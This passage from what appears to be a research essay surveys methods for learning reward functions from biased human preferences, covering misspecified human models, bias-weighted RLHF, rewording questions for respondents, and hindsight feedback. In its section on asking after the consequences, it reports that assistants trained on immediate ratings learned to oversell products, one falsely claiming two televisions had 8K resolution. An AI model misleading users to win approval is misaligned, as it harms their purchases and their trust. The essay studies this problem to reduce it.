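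Shah and colleagues also tried a version with no known rewards, which assumed only that people are close to rational. It obtained 86% on average when the network started as a rational planner. Without that starting point it obtained 3%, so almost all of its performance depended on the assumption of near-rationality.

For judgements about lives, the tasks with known rewards would be comparisons where one life is obviously better. People may answer those correctly but still misjudge the difficult ones, and the program would then learn that they have no bias. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

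### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human bias will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much a small mistake in it would affect the learned reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any dataset, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model but whose true reward function is very far from the fitted one. Hong and colleagues prove this by constructing someone who behaves strangely in exactly the cases in the dataset, which real people are unlikely to do.

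The encouraging result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. In that case

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in the human model, and c measures how quickly the observed behaviour becomes less probable as the assumed reward moves away from the best fit. A better model of people therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

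The researchers checked this with simulated biases and with recordings of 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The program's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved as the researchers moved their model of the players from near-perfect play towards how they actually played.

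The guarantee is weaker for decisions with distant consequences. If the designer misjudges how short-sighted people are, the limit on the model's error includes the factor 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*)), where γ and γ\* are the assumed and actual discount factors per step. This factor is roughly 100 when both are near 0.9 and roughly 10,000 when both are near 0.99. A reward function for whole lives would need discount factors close to 1. The result also assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the human model were correct, so it doesn't help in choosing between two explanations that fit the data equally well.

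*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exactly which mistakes several common models of behaviour can tolerate. It concludes that designers will never realistically eliminate such mistakes, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows several sources of feedback to deviate from the truth and bounds the resulting loss in terms of their total deviation. A bias that affects every answer adds to this total each time, so the bound offers little protection against it.

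*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what is best for them. Even if such a person ends up choosing well, their behaviour may reveal little about the options they rejected. By also assuming that the person is noisily rational, the paper can bound the error in the inferred rewards, with a bound that depends on how often the person visited each situation. Few people try more than a handful of careers, so the bound would be loose for most of the lives they could have had.

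### Giving suspect answers less weight

A designer may be able to tell which answers are suspect without a full model of the bias. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased only in some contexts, and how much it helps to have a flag that marks those contexts. If 1% of questions are affected, a program that picks questions at random has to ask roughly 100 to include one affected question, whereas a program with the flag can select the affected questions directly.

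Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a rough flag of this kind. It reads the question, both options and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter β, which is normally the same for every answer, then becomes

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

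where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets, they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. An answer with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

Both datasets consist of questions that tend to trigger known biases. A typical question describes Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second option, although it can't be more likely than the first. The BRU dataset has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and the CogBias dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases.

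The researchers did not collect new answers from people. They simulated biased feedback by including three labels that favoured the biased answer for every label that favoured the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often that language model answered new CogBias questions correctly, including results for other ratios:

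| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

The language model got 42% right before any of this training, so with adjusted weights it improved even though most of its training labels were wrong. On BRU, the adjusted version got 49% right, compared with about 10% for fixed β. Its 8-point lead over the untrained model was too small to distinguish from chance, because the test had only 21 questions.

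The loss function explains how the method works. If d is the score of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, the loss for one answer and its slope are

loss = log(1 + exp(−βd))

slope = −β / (1 + exp(βd))

The slope is negative for every positive β, so training always pushes the chosen option's score up. A low β weakens the push but never reverses it. When the two scores are equal, each label pushes with strength β/2. If each question is treated separately and has three biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer ends up with the higher score only if β for the biased labels is less than a third of β for the correct one.

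If the judge gives the correct answer a D of 0.35 and the biased answer 0.45, their β values are 0.82 and 0.18. Three biased labels then have less combined weight than the single correct one (0.55 against 0.82), so the correct answer wins. If the judge is less sure, with D at 0.38 and 0.42, the β values are 0.65 and 0.35, and the biased answer wins because its three labels together outweigh the correct one.

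The result therefore depends heavily on the judge. Adjusting β improved the share of correct answers by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues argue that the method works even with a poor judge, because the weights still helped more than they harmed on average with added noise. But they calculated this from the weights alone, without training new models, and the weights can help on average without overcoming a three-to-one majority.

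The judge also has to do more than recognise that a question is likely to trigger a bias. On BRU, when the researchers adjusted β using only the question, performance was no better than with fixed β. The judge has to indicate which answer is biased, so the final ranking partly reflects its opinion of the right answer.

This is reasonable for Linda, because probability theory settles the question. Nothing settles the choice between Life A and Life B in the same way. Suppose again that B is truly better by 1 and that 62% of people choose A because they dislike its weaker ending. The fitted advantage of B depends on how much weight the judge leaves to the answers that favour A:

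| β for answers favouring A | β for answers favouring B | Fitted difference (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Only a β of about 0.29 gives the true difference, and this value can't be inferred from the answers. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ for CogBias by checking which values worked best on questions with known answers. If people have a considered preference for lives that end well, the same procedure would override that preference.

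The researchers acknowledge this risk of paternalism and argue that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. But psychologists have also studied the influence of endings for decades, and it is still disputed whether that influence is an error.

### Changing the question or training the respondent

A designer can try to make people answer the way the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with the delivery-van task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They wanted people to judge clips either by partial return (the rewards in the clip) or by regret (the shortfall from the best driving).

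Some people saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it. Others learned to calculate one of these figures, practised with feedback, and then judged clips from the same task or from a new one about a spaceship. For a further group, the researchers changed only the question. They replaced the standard "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by partial return, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret.

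| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people in the same task | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people in a different task | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Too small to distinguish from chance |

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task tired people out. In practice, designers can't show people the figures, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Rewording the question takes the least effort but can have unexpected effects. In a version of the task where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider the expected outcome, but the clearest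 effect was to move their answers towards regret.

Most of these changes helped the program learn to drive well, but training people to judge by partial return in the same task did not. Their answers fitted the assumed model better, yet the program learned to drive worse than it did from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem with partial return, where accurate answers can still leave the best behaviour undetermined.

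The researchers say they aim to change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is believable in the van task, because everyone had learned the same rewards and the researchers could check the result against them. We have no known rewards to check against for a whole life. If we taught people to add up a value for each year before comparing A and B, they would choose B, which totals 555 to A's 540. An additive model would then fit their answers very well, but mainly because we had told them to add. People who had preferred A for its shape would have had no way to express that preference.

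Asking a clearer question is easier to defend. The designer could ask which life contains more happiness in total and explain what "total" means. This could prevent the confusion that may have affected judgements of Jen's life. But the answers would measure beliefs about happiness, and the designer would still have to decide whether happiness is all that matters.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking people different questions and collecting a set of answers to each. In their example, we learn from partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret that we should not buy a ticket. Similarly, we could ask which of two people had the better life and, separately, which of them made better decisions, so that the program would not have to infer which question people were answering.

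### Asking after the consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they get it have to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings teaches an assistant to raise false hopes. In their method, a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing this outcome. If the simulation leaves out what the assistant said, the assistant gains nothing by overselling an option, even when the simulation is inaccurate.

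They trained assistants to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, using a language model in place of human evaluators. They then tested the shopping assistants on 200 people. Each person had a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. People rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement:

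| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The usefulness score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a product that met the requirement, it was the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so their immediate ratings did not reveal this.

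This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when a person can check the result. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a verdict only in that case and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. But someone who has left a marriage can't check what would have happened if they had stayed. A simulation could describe that life, but they would then be comparing described lives again, with the usual biases.

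Hindsight can also introduce errors. Because of duration neglect, someone who rates a career after retiring may give too little weight to 30 contented years.

Companies also cannot rely on people to report regret. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of Claude conversations, but they consider this a lower bound. Someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

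### Tests on people's own lives

None of these experiments trained a system on people's judgements about their own lives. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It presents BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again after they may have acted on it. BITE covers nine topics, including careers, relationships and fitness. For example, if someone asks for travel advice and later receives a booking confirmation, the extension asks whether the advice influenced their decision and whether they would now rate the advice differently.

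Eight people used the BITE extension for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, and they attributed this to checking other sources or reconsidering their options rather than to the passage of time. With so few people, the result is only suggestive, and two weeks is too short to judge a change of career. The extension does not train the chatbot, and the researchers do not claim that the later ratings are correct.

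*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) combines users' ratings with an objective score, weighting the two according to how much users know about health. It estimates that if the coach always used its software tools instead of never using them, the objective score would rise but satisfaction would fall for two of four groups of users. The estimates are very uncertain, but they show that the choice of weights can decide which version of the coach looks better.

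Outside AI, health economists have used measurements of loss aversion to correct people's choices between imagined versions of their own future. Bernheim and colleagues have combined choices with reports of feelings, though only for choices involving small sums of money.

A designer could combine the two kinds of evidence about lives A and B. Suppose choices put A ahead by 0.5, while reports from people living through such years put B ahead by 1 on the same scale. If reports get a weight of w and choices get the rest, B's combined lead is

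w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−0.5) = 1.5w − 0.5

so B comes out ahead if w is more than a third. A hedonist would set w close to 1, provided the reports were accurate. Someone who thinks that the shape of a life matters in itself would set it lower, because reports of how each year feels leave the shape out.
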